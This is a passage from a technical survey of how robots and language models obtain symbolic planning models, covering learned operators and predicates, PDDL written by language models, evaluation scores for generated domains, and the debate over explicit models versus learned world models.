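When o stands for the package and l for the place, each record adds hold(o) and deletes at(o, l) and free(), so all three records belong in one group. The facts common to their "before" states are rAt(l), at(o, l) and free(), which are the preconditions in the hand-written schema. If the robot had made only the first two records, the intersection would also have contained sealed(o). The learned action would then apply only to taped packages, and the planner would find no plan for delivering an untaped one.

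With correct records, intersection never drops a real precondition that the vocabulary can express, but it keeps any irrelevant fact that happened to hold every time. If an irrelevant fact holds in half of all picks, independently from one pick to the next, it remains after ten records about 0.1 per cent of the time. If it holds in nine picks out of ten, it remains 35 per cent of the time, and the program needs 44 records to bring that risk below 1 per cent. If a demonstrator's habit makes the fact hold in every pick, more records from that demonstrator will not remove it.

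Shao and colleagues found such a case on a real robot. The operator for taking an object off a red plate required something to be on a white plate, because something was there in every demonstration. They present this as a sign that the system picks up the structure of its data, but a planner would treat the coincidence as a requirement and might put something on the white plate unnecessarily.

Grouping by effect also lets one skill have several operators. In a painting task that Silver and colleagues used in 2021, the robot had to grip an object from the side to put it on a shelf and from the top to put it in a box. Their program, LOFT, put the two grips into different groups and learned an operator for each, so the planner could choose the grip that suited the later step. An older rule-learning method merged the two grips into one "holding" operator.

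LOFT also replaced plain intersection with a search. It starts from all the facts in one recorded state and drops them one at a time, looking for the set of conditions with the highest score:

10 × (successes that the conditions cover) − (cases where the conditions held but the effect did not follow).

Dropping an irrelevant fact lets the conditions cover more successes, but dropping a real precondition makes them cover failures too. The method therefore needs records of failures, which the researchers collected by having the robot try random actions in states from the demonstrations. In the painting task, LOFT learned from 2,819 transitions in 16 seconds and solved every test problem. Graph neural networks trained on the same data for up to nearly seven hours solved none within the ten-second limit. When LOFT had very little data in a block-stacking domain, however, it did slightly worse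 than a planner with no operators, probably because bad operators steer the search away from good plans.

LOFT received all its predicates from people, 14 of them in the painting task. When the researchers withheld some at random, performance fell quickly.

### Choosing predicates that help a planner

In 2022, Silver and colleagues studied how to learn the predicates themselves for bilevel planning. In this approach, a planner first finds a logical plan. For each action in the plan, a learned sampler proposes continuous details, such as where to grip, and a simulator checks whether the action produces the predicted facts. If no choice of details works, the planner produces another logical plan. The logical model can therefore leave out some geometry, because the simulator catches the resulting mistakes, though this takes extra time.

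This changes what counts as a good set of predicates. LatPlan chooses symbols from which it can rebuild the image, and other methods choose symbols that predict the next logical state. Silver and colleagues argue that the predicates only have to guide the detailed planning, so a program should score them by how quickly they let a planner find a plan that works. People supply the few predicates needed to state goals. The program then does the following:

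1. It generates 200 candidate predicates from a small grammar, simplest first. A candidate may compare one feature of an object with a threshold, negate another predicate, or state that something holds for all objects.
2. It adds each candidate in turn to the current set, learns operators with the enlarged set, and estimates how long planning would take on the demonstrated tasks.
3. It keeps the candidate that lowers the estimate most, and repeats until none helps.

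Measuring the real planning time would mean training samplers for every candidate set. The estimate avoids this by comparing the length c of a logical plan with the length c* of the demonstration. It puts the chance that the plan will work at

(1 − ε) · ε^|c − c*|, with ε = 0.00001.

The demonstrator is nearly optimal, so a plan much shorter than the demonstration has probably left out something necessary. The estimate also counts the states the search generates, which penalises predicates that make planning slow.

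In the delivery example, the goal predicate is at, and the demonstration for one package has four steps.

| Predicates | Shortest plan in the learned model | Estimated chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| at | place(p, B) | about 10⁻¹⁵ |
| at, hold | pick(p, A), place(p, B) | about 10⁻¹⁰ |
| at, hold, rAt | move(C, A), pick(p, A), move(A, B), place(p, B) | 0.99999 |

If `at` is the only predicate, the recorded facts don't distinguish a robot that holds the package from one that doesn't, so the model lets the robot put down a package it never picked up. A demonstration with two packages at A shows why the model needs the predicate `free()`. Without `free()`, the model lets the robot carry both packages at once and finish in six steps, while the demonstrator took eight.

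The program needed 50 to 200 demonstrations in each of four simulated robot domains. With the invented predicates, the planner solved 97 to 100 per cent of held-out tasks with more objects, about the same as with hand-made ones. With the goal predicates alone, it solved 40 per cent in the easiest domain and at most 3 per cent in the others. In the easiest domain, the program also invented a predicate meaning "this block is on no target", which stopped the planner from moving blocks already in place, and planning was seven times faster than with the hand-made set.

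A rival method that minimised prediction errors chose sensible predicates but stopped adding them too early. In block stacking, adding "this block is in the gripper" was enough to predict every recorded transition, but the planner also needed predicates for whether each block was clear and whether the gripper was empty.

People still supplied the low-level controllers, the numerical features of each object and an exact simulator for this experiment. A planner that used the hand-made predicates also produced the demonstrations, so somebody had already written the model that the program was meant to make unnecessary.

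### Neural predicates

Predicates built from thresholds work when an object's state is a few numbers, but not when the input is a camera image. IVNTR, the system in *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025), instead uses a neural classifier for each predicate. It needs no labels for whether the predicate is true in each image. The program picks a possible effect of each action on the predicate and trains the classifier to match those effects.

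For free(), the correct guess over the actions pick, place and move is (−1, +1, 0), meaning that pick makes it false, place makes it true, and move doesn't change it. The classifier's output must then change from true to false across every recorded pick, change from false to true across every place, and stay the same across every move. If the guess is (−1, 0, 0) instead, then in a recording with two deliveries the output must be false after the first pick and true just before the second pick, but no action between them may change it. No classifier can do this, so the training error stays high and the program discards the guess.

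With three actions there are 3³ = 27 guesses for a predicate, and with ten there are 59,049. IVNTR searches them with a tree, using the training error to decide where to look next. The resulting predicates can be hard to describe. In one domain, the operator for dropping an object requires two unnamed predicates. They become true when the robot has looked at the target and walked onto a platform, so they mainly enforce the order of the actions.

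A foundation model can shorten this search by supplying common sense. VisualPredicator, a 2024 system by Liang, Kumar and colleagues, has a language model propose predicates as short programs, which can query a vision-language model about an image. In *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a related system, Pix2Pred, on photographs of cluttered tables. Without specially written prompts, it failed to propose essential predicates, such as whether the hand is empty. Even when the researchers gave it the right predicates, it produced workable plans for only 33 per cent of held-out table-cleaning tasks, because its vision-language model, GPT-4o, often mislabelled the images. A newer model might label them better.

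Wang and colleagues' own system, UniPred, combines the two approaches. A language model completes a partial PDDL file, and UniPred extracts the new predicates and their guessed effects. It trains a classifier for each predicate, converts the training error into a score from 0 to 100, and returns it to the language model, which proposes better effects. A search like the one from 2022 then selects the predicates that help planning. UniPred was much faster than IVNTR but not much more successful.

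| Domain | UniPred, held-out tasks solved | IVNTR, held-out tasks solved | UniPred, learning time | IVNTR, learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 95% | 94% | 20 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Blocks | 82% | 73% | 68 minutes | 3.6 hours |
| Tools | 100% | 100% | 3.3 hours | 12.5 hours |

When the researchers removed the names of actions and known predicates from the prompt, success stayed about the same but learning took three times as long, almost as long as with IVNTR. So the language model's knowledge of words like "wipe" speeds up learning, while the recorded transitions determine the quality of the result.

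Another part of UniPred mattered more for whether the robot could do some tasks at all. To wipe a table, the robot first has to clear it of toys. A fixed list of an action's effects can't include "no toy is on the table", because picking up a toy makes that true only if it is the last one. UniPred's planner therefore applies each action to the basic facts and then computes such summary facts from the result. Neither UniPred nor IVNTR solved any of the simulated table-cleaning tasks without this step, but with it they solved 93 and 92 per cent of the held-out ones, respectively.

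The three domains in the table used 500 demonstrations each, but the real robot had only 20 per domain, recorded by a person steering the arm remotely. UniPred needed to train only small classifiers because they sat on top of a pretrained vision network that had already learned general visual features. On held-out tasks, it produced workable plans from photographs 92 per cent of the time for table cleaning and 98 per cent for fetching objects from clutter. Wang and colleagues also scored physical runs, giving 1 for success on the first attempt and less for success on a later one. UniPred scored 0.78 for cleaning and 0.87 for fetching, while a person choosing the actions for the same robot scored 0.87 and 0.95. The method still takes the low-level controllers as given and assumes that each one has fixed logical effects.

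### From five minutes of play to twelve thousand videos

SymSkill learns predicates, operators and skills together, so it doesn't need to be given controllers. It cuts each recording at the moments when an object starts or stops moving, so nobody has to mark where one skill ends. Its predicates describe relative positions. For example, "the lid is on the pan" holds when the lid's position and angle relative to the pan are close enough to those in the demonstrations. SymSkill uses a vision-language model only to name the object that the gripper is carrying something towards.

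This focus on geometry keeps the data needs low. With five to ten demonstrations per task, SymSkill succeeded in 85 per cent of trials on twelve simulated kitchen tasks. When the researchers replaced its motion controller with a diffusion policy, a popular kind of imitation learner, the success rate fell to 3 per cent on the same data. The learned logic also let the robot combine skills in new ways. Its operator for taking food out of a cabinet included the learned precondition that the door is open. When asked to move cheese from a closed cabinet to the counter and leave the door shut, the planner scheduled opening the door first, although no demonstration had covered the whole task. On a real arm, SymSkill learned eleven operators from about five minutes of unscripted handling. However, the laboratory tracked every object with motion capture, which a robot in an ordinary kitchen wouldn't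 have.

In *UniDomain*, Ye, Xiao and colleagues (2025) aimed for breadth. They had a vision-language model write a small PDDL domain for each of 12,393 robot videos from a public dataset. A language model then invented test problems for each domain, a planner tried to solve them, and a language model checked a plan for violations of common sense. Domains that kept failing were revised or discarded. Together, the domains contain 3,137 operators and 2,875 predicates.

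Such a collection is too large and inconsistent to plan with directly, because different videos use different names for the same thing. Ye and colleagues therefore retrieved 40 of the small domains for their tests and merged them into one with 61 operators. With the merged domain, the planner solved 85 per cent of 100 household and block-stacking tasks, and found an optimal plan for 83 per cent. It solved only 19 per cent when it used the single closest small domain for each task, so most of the benefit came from combining what different videos showed. A person steered the robot in these tests, so they measure only planning. Each operator is also based on very little data, usually a single clip, and on what the vision-language model already knew about kitchens. In that respect UniDomain resembles systems that write models from text.

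Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues (2026) use no human demonstrations. In *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data*, a simulated arm made 160,000 random pick-and-place moves with blocks, and a network learned to predict how each move shifts the blocks. The discrete signals in the network's narrowest layer became the symbols, much as in LatPlan. Operators that kept only the most common outcome of each action solved 62 per cent of one-action problems and 22 per cent of five-action problems. Keeping all the outcomes with their frequencies raised these figures to 72 and 29 per cent.

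The group then added a second network that simulates each symbolic plan before the robot executes it, and a slow search over exact positions for cases where no plan passes. These additions raised the success rate on the longest problems to 60 per cent. Symbolic planning handled about three-fifths of all problems in a few milliseconds, while the slow search took nearly a second. When symbolic planning failed, it was usually because the random moves had never included the transition that the plan needed, which a demonstrator can easily provide.

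### A model from a graph of demonstrations

Lorang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*, also learn both the logical model and the skills, but they use the pattern of possible moves instead of what the states look like. Their system works in five steps:

1. **Build a graph.** Each demonstration shows one skill, with a picture of the scene before and after. The pictures are the nodes and the skill is a labelled arrow between them. At this stage a node has no facts inside it.
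2. **Reduce it.** The program merges nodes that are equivalent, meaning that the same labelled arrows lead from them to equivalent nodes.
3. **Infer the model.** An answer-set solver, a program that finds solutions to a set of logical rules, looks for the simplest objects, predicates and operators that would generate exactly this graph. A script translates the result into PDDL.
4. **Filter the observations.** For each skill, the system keeps only the objects that the operator changes, and gives their positions relative to the gripper. RePReL did something similar with dependency statements that people wrote, but here the filter comes from the learned operators.
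5. **Train the skills.** The system splits a move into reaching, gripping, reaching again and releasing, and trains a diffusion policy for each part. Such a policy learns to remove random noise from the demonstrator's movements, and can then turn pure noise into a suitable movement.

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves disks between pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one, shows how much the solver can recover. From the graph for three disks and three pegs, it produced one operator that moves x2 from x3 onto x1:

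| Part | Solver's output | Reading that the researchers gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | p1(x1, x1), p1(x2, x2), p1(x2, x3), p2(x1, x2) | x1 and x2 are clear, x2 is on x3, x1 is larger than x2 |
| Adds | p1(x2, x1), p1(x3, x3) | x2 is on x1, x3 is clear |
| Deletes | p1(x1, x1), p1(x2, x3) | x1 is not clear, x2 is not on x3 |

The system started with no information about size or stacking. To keep the model small, the solver used one predicate for two purposes, so p1(x, y) means "x is on y" but p1(x, x) means "nothing is on x". This causes no problems for a planner, but it might confuse a person checking the model.

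In simulation, the system stacked cubes almost perfectly after five demonstrations. It solved the three-disk Hanoi puzzle reliably, while imitation learners without a logical model failed completely even with 500 demonstrations of the full solution. The learned operator also applied to puzzles with up to seven disks and five pegs, where the remaining failures came from imprecise movements. Lorang and colleagues also tested it on kitchen, assembly and forklift tasks.

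A person still has to name the skill in each demonstration and say which pictures show the same situation. Neither job requires knowledge of planning, but matching the pictures takes more work as the graph grows. The method also assumes that the graph is complete and correct. Since the solver must reproduce the graph exactly, it would treat a legal move that nobody demonstrated as impossible. A complete graph of the three-disk puzzle has 27 positions and 78 legal moves, so if a person has to supply all of them, the figure of five demonstrations greatly understates how much teaching the method needs. Lorang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same kind of solver handled missing and wrong arrows, but their own demonstrations came from a script in simulation.

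The solver also took about a day on the kitchen domain, and the rule it found for cooking refers to one particular pot and stove instead of using variables. The rule is correct for the kitchen in the graph, but a planner could not apply it to a second pot.

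## The case for logical models written by language models

A program can't learn a domain model from records of a task until someone produces those records. A written description of the task is often easier to get, and large language models already hold much general knowledge about kitchens, warehouses and tools. Since 2023, several groups have therefore used language models to write the PDDL.

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University makes this argument most strongly in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam et al., 2024). They describe a language model as a vast but unreliable memory that can suggest what a gripper does, which details a customer left out, or roughly what a plan should look like. They argue that nobody should rely on it to work out how a long series of actions will interact, and that this should be left to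 planners and validators because they come with guarantees.

### The 2023 failures and the LLM-Modulo loop

The group's original evidence came from PlanBench, a set of test problems in the style of the planning competition, and from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). On average, about 12 per cent of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. The success rate fell further when the actions and objects were given unrelated names, a change that does not affect a symbolic planner, so the researchers concluded that the models were mostly recalling similar plans. Asking GPT-4 to check its own work did not help, and on graph-colouring puzzles it made the results worse, because GPT-4 failed to recognise some of its correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones.

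Newer language models plan far better unaided, so these figures are out of date. The case for the proposed division of labour doesn't depend entirely on the figures, because a plan that passes a sound check is valid even if the model that produced it is unreliable.

In the LLM-Modulo loop, the language model drafts a plan and several checking programs, called critics, examine it. VAL can check preconditions and goals, for instance, while other critics check a budget or a timetable. If a critic finds a fault, a controller uses its feedback to write a new prompt and the language model tries again. The loop returns a plan only when every critic of correctness accepts it, so its answers are as reliable as those critics. It may never return a plan, because the language model may never propose a correct one. With VAL as the critic, the loop solved 82 per cent of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds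 and 70 per cent of Logistics problems, but only about 10 per cent in a version of Blocksworld with misleading names. An expert approves the domain model once and a user fills the gaps in each new problem, but neither takes part in the loop itself.

Kambhampati and colleagues object to systems that use a language model only to translate requests into PDDL, because this limits requests to what PDDL can express and a planner can solve. Their example is travel planning, where a trip must stay within a fixed budget but should also include a sensible variety of sights. On a benchmark of such trips, GPT-3.5 had planned 0.7 per cent successfully, and the loop raised this about sixfold. They concede that when a planner can solve a problem, it may need orders of magnitude less computation than the loop.

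### Writing the problem file

In the easier of the two translation jobs, an engineer has already written the schemas, and the language model only has to turn a request such as "you are at C, take the package from A to B" into a list of objects, initial facts and a goal. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on this job with 20 problems in each of seven domains. The prompt included one worked example from the same domain. The planner Fast Downward then searched for a plan, and GPT-4 translated the result back into English.

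| Domain | Valid plans, GPT-4 planning alone | Valid plans, GPT-4 writing the problem file |
|---|---|---|
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 0% | 100% |
| Grippers (carrying objects between rooms) | 50% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 30% | 90% |
| Tyreworld (changing wheels) | 15% | 90% |
| Storage (moving crates) | 25% | 85% |
| Termes (building towers) | 0% | 20% |
| Floortile | 0% | 0% |

Without the worked example, the method solved no problems in any domain. With it, most failures came from a mistake in the problem file, typically a missing initial fact. In Floortile, GPT-4 failed to connect some of the tiles, so the robots could not reach them. Similarly, if free() were left out of the delivery problem, the robot could never pick anything up. Such errors are at least easy to notice, since the planner finds no plan.

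### Writing the domain model

In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 did the harder job of writing the schemas. It received a short description of one action at a time and wrote the action's parameters, preconditions and effects, along with an English definition of each new predicate. Later actions could reuse earlier predicates. GPT-4 then went through all the actions again with the full list of predicates, because an early action may depend on a property that first comes up in a later one. For example, the possibility that a piece of furniture is closed might first come up in the action for opening it.

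The three test domains had 41 actions, with more than 400 parameters and conditions in total. Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors, only three of them in syntax. Most of the others were missing preconditions or effects. For instance, GPT-4's schema for picking up an object did not require the object to have nothing stacked on top of it, although GPT-4 already had a predicate for stacking. When the researchers explained the 56 factual errors in ordinary English, GPT-4 corrected them all after 59 messages.

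With the corrected models, Fast Downward solved 95 per cent of the household tasks and all the Logistics tasks. GPT-4 planning alone solved 15 per cent of the household tasks and none of the Logistics tasks. When VAL checked GPT-4's plans against the same models, as in the LLM-Modulo loop, those figures rose to 48 and 33 per cent. On problems that fit PDDL, then, the planner searched much better than GPT-4, even when GPT-4 had a validator to correct it. But GPT-4's drafts respected requests that the predicates couldn't express, such as fetching a fork before a plate, and they rarely included the oddities that the planner sometimes produced, such as resting a knife on a toaster.

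Guan and colleagues also stress that a person's correction to the domain model improves every later plan, unlike a correction to a single plan.

### A missing effect in the delivery domain

Suppose a language model writes the delivery domain and makes one mistake, in pick:

```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?o - package ?l - place)
  :precondition (and (rAt ?l) (at ?o ?l) (free))
  :effect (and (hold ?o) (not (free))))
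```

The effect should also delete (at ?o ?l). Otherwise, a package the robot has taken from A still counts as being at A, and after the delivery it counts as being at both A and B.

Most systems that write PDDL run a loop of five steps, and the mistake can get through nearly all of them:

1. The language model generates the domain model, and often a problem file as well.
2. A parser checks brackets, predicate names, types and numbers of arguments. The faulty schema passes, because PDDL doesn't require an action to delete anything.
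3. A planner tries to solve a sample problem. For one package going from A to B, it returns the usual four steps, which are correct.
4. A validator checks the plan. If it uses the generated model, it accepts whatever that model allows, so only a check from outside the model can expose the mistake.
5. If any step fails, the language model receives the error message and repairs the file. Here nothing has failed, so there is no repair.

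Ordinary deliveries will never reveal the problem to someone who asks for shortest plans. If every package has a single destination, a shortest plan in the faulty model is also a shortest plan in reality. The trouble starts when a package has to come back. Suppose there is a scale at B and an action weigh(o, l), which makes weighed(o) true if the robot, the package and a scale are all at l. The robot starts at C with the package at A, and the goal is {weighed(p), at(p, A)}. A correct plan has eight steps:

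move(C, A), pick(p, A), move(A, B), place(p, B), weigh(p, B), pick(p, B), move(B, A), place(p, A).

In the faulty model, at(p, A) stays true throughout, so the planner stops after the weighing and leaves the package at B. The robot can perform all five actions in reality, so it carries out the plan without an error.

### Why the scores disagree

A researcher who has a correct reference model can judge a generated one in several ways. A parser can check its syntax, and a planner can check whether problems posed in it are solvable. The researcher can also count how many of the reference's preconditions and effects appear in the generated model, but a language model may choose different predicates to describe the same world, so someone has to match the predicates first.

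Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, compare behaviour instead. They generate a set of plans P from the reference model and a set P′ from the generated model, then validate each set in the other model. For one problem, the score is

½ × (share of P that is valid in the generated model + share of P′ that is valid in the reference).

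If the first share is low, the generated model is too strict because it forbids plans that work, and if the second is low, it is too permissive. In the weighing problem, with one shortest plan from each model, the scores distinguish the faulty pick from an opposite mistake, in which move wrongly requires an empty gripper.

| Score | pick does not delete at(o, l) | move also requires free() |
|---|---|---|
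| Syntax | passes | passes |
| Solvability | passes | fails |
| Reference conditions and effects present | 17 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Correct plan valid in the generated model | yes | no |
| Generated plan valid in the reference | no | there is none |
| Behavioural score | 50% | 0% |

The model that contains every correct condition solves no problems, because it also contains conditions that should not be there, which this count ignores. The model that passes both automatic checks leaves the package at B, although the goal was to have it back at A.

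### Benchmarks and repair systems

Text2World, a 2025 benchmark for domain models, measures syntax, solvability and similarity to a reference. According to *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark also supplies descriptions of the predicates and does not test whether the resulting plans work.

*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NL-PDDL-Bench, which covers problem files for existing domains. The benchmark was built from about 460,000 solvable problems in 13 domains, and the paper tests several small models on 1,000 of them. Of the files Llama 3.1 8B wrote, 76 per cent parsed, but the planner could solve only about 10 per cent of those. After the model was trained on correct examples, 86 per cent parsed and 80 per cent of those were solvable. Up to five rounds of repair with the planner's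 error messages raised solvability by less than one more percentage point, so nearly all the improvement came from training. Repair mattered more for GPT-OSS-20B, which had become worse with training. Here too, a file's similarity to the correct one is a poor guide to whether it can be solved. If a problem has 20 facts and the generated file omits one essential road, the two files are 95 per cent alike by the benchmark's measure, but the generated problem has no solution.

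*Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents LLM-DMGR, a system that writes whole domain models. A grammar parser first extracts relations such as "robot at room" from the description, and the system adds definitions from WordNet and VerbNet, two databases of word meanings. It then checks each action for syntax errors and duplicate predicates. Finally, it runs several planners on one sample problem. The process ends as soon as one planner finds a plan. If they all fail, language models debate the cause and suggest a repair.

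On ten competition domains with ten test problems each, LLM-DMGR solved 95 per cent of the problems with DeepSeek-v4-flash and 93 per cent with GPT-5-mini. A single attempt without repairs solved 53 and 71 per cent, respectively. A problem counted as solved if a planner found a plan in the generated model, so the faulty pick would score 100 per cent on ordinary deliveries and the system would never try to repair it. In Grippers, GPT-5-mini's models did solve every problem while missing 12 per cent of the true effects.

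Laule and colleagues tested their own system, PDDLCoder, more strictly. An agent receives English descriptions of the domain and the problem and writes a PDDL file for each, choosing its own actions for up to 50 steps. Its editing tool rejects changes that break the syntax, and another tool runs Fast Downward and reports why planning failed. The language model also reviews each plan in a separate call. It receives the English descriptions and the plan but not the PDDL, so it checks whether the steps make sense. The researchers then run the final plan in a simulator of the correct domain. They used 106 problems from four domains, one of which they invented for the purpose. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, the results were as follows.

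| System | Syntax error | No plan | Wrong plan | Correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| PDDLCoder without the plan review | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| PDDLCoder's tools in a fixed order | 19 | 2 | 25 | 60 |
| NL2Plan, an earlier system | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 |

Without the review, almost as many files passed the parser and the planner, but the number of wrong plans tripled. Most of the loss came from the invented domain, where a robot sorts rings on pegs. The language model often left out the rule that a ring under another ring cannot move, and the review caught the resulting plans. The same language model, reasoning step by step without PDDL, solved 79 problems, more than NL2Plan, so a badly written logical model can be worse than none.

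PDDLCoder's success also depends heavily on the language model it uses. It produced 65 correct plans with Gemma 4 31B and none with Llama 4 Scout. Laule and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so small differences between systems may be due to chance.

### Checking a model that has no reference

All these benchmarks rely on a correct domain model that the language model doesn't see. An engineer who needs a language model to write a model of a new domain has no such correct model. Critics can therefore say that the promised guarantees are circular, because VAL certifies a plan only against a domain model written by the language model, which is itself unreliable. The plan review in PDDLCoder partly answers this objection, but a language model that misreads the description when writing the schemas may misread it again when reviewing the plan.

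LLM-Modulo relies on human review to catch such errors. Guan and colleagues make review easier by translating each schema back into English, so the reviewer doesn't need to know PDDL. A missing effect is still easy to overlook. In the English version of the faulty pick action, the robot now holds the package and its gripper is no longer empty, and a reader may assume that the package has left the shelf. PDDL experts found the 59 errors, so the study doesn't show how many an ordinary user would have caught. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) had GPT-4o simplify existing domain models, for instance by merging "book hotel" and "book Airbnb" into one action. Experts had to check the output there too. GPT-4o generally succeeded in simple settings, on examples written for the study, but handled actions better than the predicates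 that describe the state.

Test plans need less expertise. Someone who knows the work writes a few plans that are certainly correct, and a validator replays them in the generated model. This exposes a model that is too strict, such as the one where move requires an empty gripper. The faulty pick goes undetected because removing a delete effect never makes a working plan fail when preconditions and goals only require facts to be true.

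Oswald and colleagues therefore add a check in the other direction. From the reference model, they compute sets of actions such that every correct plan contains at least one action from each set. In the weighing problem, every correct plan includes place(p, A), because the package has to leave A and come back. The five-step plan from the faulty model doesn't include it, so the system sends the language model a message that the action is missing. There are usually several such messages, so the system can try them separately, keep the repaired models, and continue from the one that fails the fewest test plans.

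They tried this on eight domains, with 20 runs per domain for each method. With GPT-5-mini, the average behavioural score was 54 per cent without feedback, 68 per cent with test plans and search, 72 per cent with required actions and search, and 71 per cent with both kinds of feedback combined. Search was often no better than picking a message at random. With both kinds of feedback and search, GPT-5-mini produced a model with a perfect score at least once in every domain, but only in 34 of 160 runs, and an engineer without the reference model could not tell which runs those were. The test plans and required actions also came from the reference model, although a person could supply some by hand.

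The most direct way to check the model is to execute its plans in the world. *PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with guessed schemas, executes a plan and observes the result. If an action fails or the plan ends without reaching the goal, a language model proposes an explanation and revises the preconditions and effects. If a robot with the faulty pick schema finished its five steps, the package would not be at A, which would suggest that the schema may be wrong.

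Because any single explanation may be wrong, PSALM-V stores a degree of belief in each precondition and effect. It starts at 1 when the language model first proposes the condition. In each later round it shrinks by a fifth, then gains 0.2 if the language model proposes the condition again or loses 0.14 if it proposes the opposite. A belief of 1 falls to about 0.51 after three rounds without a mention and to about 0.17 after three contradictions. The system uses these numbers as probabilities when it samples the next version of the logical model to test.

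In ALFRED, a simulated household that the robot sees only in part, PSALM-V completed 74 per cent of tasks, while Claude 3.7 planning without a logical model completed 37 per cent. A domain model that Claude 3.7 wrote in one attempt scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with the correct preconditions and effects, compared with 91 for PSALM-V's models, but it completed no tasks. On a physical arm that rearranged up to five blocks, PSALM-V recovered all the preconditions and effects after about nine actions on average, even though the arm sometimes stacked the wrong block.

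People still had to supply the action names, object types and predicates. Without a predicate for whether a gripper is empty, the system could not have represented that precondition, however much experience it had. The system also needs failures to learn from. In ALFRED, PSALM-V took 158 actions and returned to the start 24 times before it had a working model, which is easy in a simulator but could be expensive with real packages.

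## The case against explicit logical models

Every method so far for obtaining a logical model needs people to write the schemas, supply the predicates or check a language model's output. Some researchers conclude that an agent is better off without such a model. Their best-known argument comes from Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

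### The bitter lesson

Sutton sees the same pattern in several fields. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first. Progress then slows, and a method that makes better use of ever cheaper computation overtakes their program. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The pattern repeated in Go twenty years later, with search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

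Sutton's argument is compatible with planning, since he names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computation grows. He wants to leave out built-in content, including "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". By that standard, the delivery planner's greedy best-first search is acceptable because it is a general method, and so is its heuristic, which a program can compute from any set of schemas. The predicates and the three schemas do not meet the standard because they are built-in human knowledge.

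In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says that knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle, but that in practice people attached to existing knowledge have neglected learning. Khurram Javed, who founded a company with him, adds that agents should plan, but with models they have learned themselves. An agent can correct such a model when a prediction fails, whereas an error in a hand-written model stays until a person notices it. For example, an agent that compared predictions with observations would catch the error in the previous section's pick schema at the first pick.

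The bitter lesson generalises from a few famous cases. Sutton told Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, that it is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and may not hold for the next 70 years. More computation also does little for a search without good guidance. If computers become a hundred times faster in ten years, a program that examines every state of the delivery problem with ten places can handle one more package, but not quite two. The guidance came from a learned value function in Go, and classical planners derive it from the schemas.

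In *Target Languages (vs. Inductive Biases) for Learning to Act and Plan*, Geffner (2021) accepts part of the complaint. He writes that the limitation of symbolic AI is "not in the languages themselves but in their ...". He proposes that programs learn schemas and policies from data but express them in a formal language with a known meaning. One of his examples is a policy for delivering packages on a grid to a single target cell. It uses four features of the state: whether the robot holds a package, the distance to the nearest package, the distance to the target, and the number of undelivered packages.

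| Condition | What the next action must do |
|---|---|
| Not holding, nearest package some distance away | Reduce that distance |
| Not holding, package in the same cell | Pick it up |
| Holding, target some distance away | Reduce that distance |
| Holding, at the target | Put the package down, so that fewer remain |

The rules don't refer to a particular grid or number of packages, so an engineer can see from their meaning why they work at any size. Geffner wrote these by hand, but he also describes a solver that finds such rules by choosing the simplest set of features that solves a few small training problems. The preference for small descriptions produces the generalization that researchers usually hope to get from a network's architecture.

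This answer does not fully address Sutton's objection. Using such a language means assuming that the world consists of objects and relations, and Sutton lists objects among the things that designers should not build in. Geffner argues that the language suits any domain and contains no knowledge of a particular one. Sutton allows something similar in computer vision, where the successful networks still have convolution and some invariances built in. The dispute is therefore about whether "the world is made of objects" is a general assumption like convolution or another human idea that learning will make unnecessary.

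### Planning inside a learned model

A learned latent world model predicts the consequences of actions. It describes each situation with a list of numbers, called a latent or hidden state, instead of logical facts, and training determines what the numbers mean. According to *From Masks to Worlds* (2025), Ha and Schmidhuber first proposed in 2018 that an agent could plan with such a model.

MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced, combines a model of this type with tree search. If it controlled the delivery robot, it would choose each action as follows:

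1. A representation function turns the camera image into a hidden state.
2. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, such as moving to A, and returns the expected reward and the next hidden state.
3. A prediction function estimates the value of that new state and gives a probability for each action that could follow.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 to grow a tree of possible futures. It spends most of its effort on promising branches and updates the values of earlier actions as it goes.
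5. The robot takes an action, usually the one that the search tried most often, and starts again from the next image.

With a reward of 1 for the delivery and a discount factor of 0.9, a well-trained network would assign a value of 0.81 to the hidden state after a move to A and 0.729 to the hidden state after a move to B. Discounting both by one more step gives action values of 0.729 and 0.656, which match those from Q-learning.

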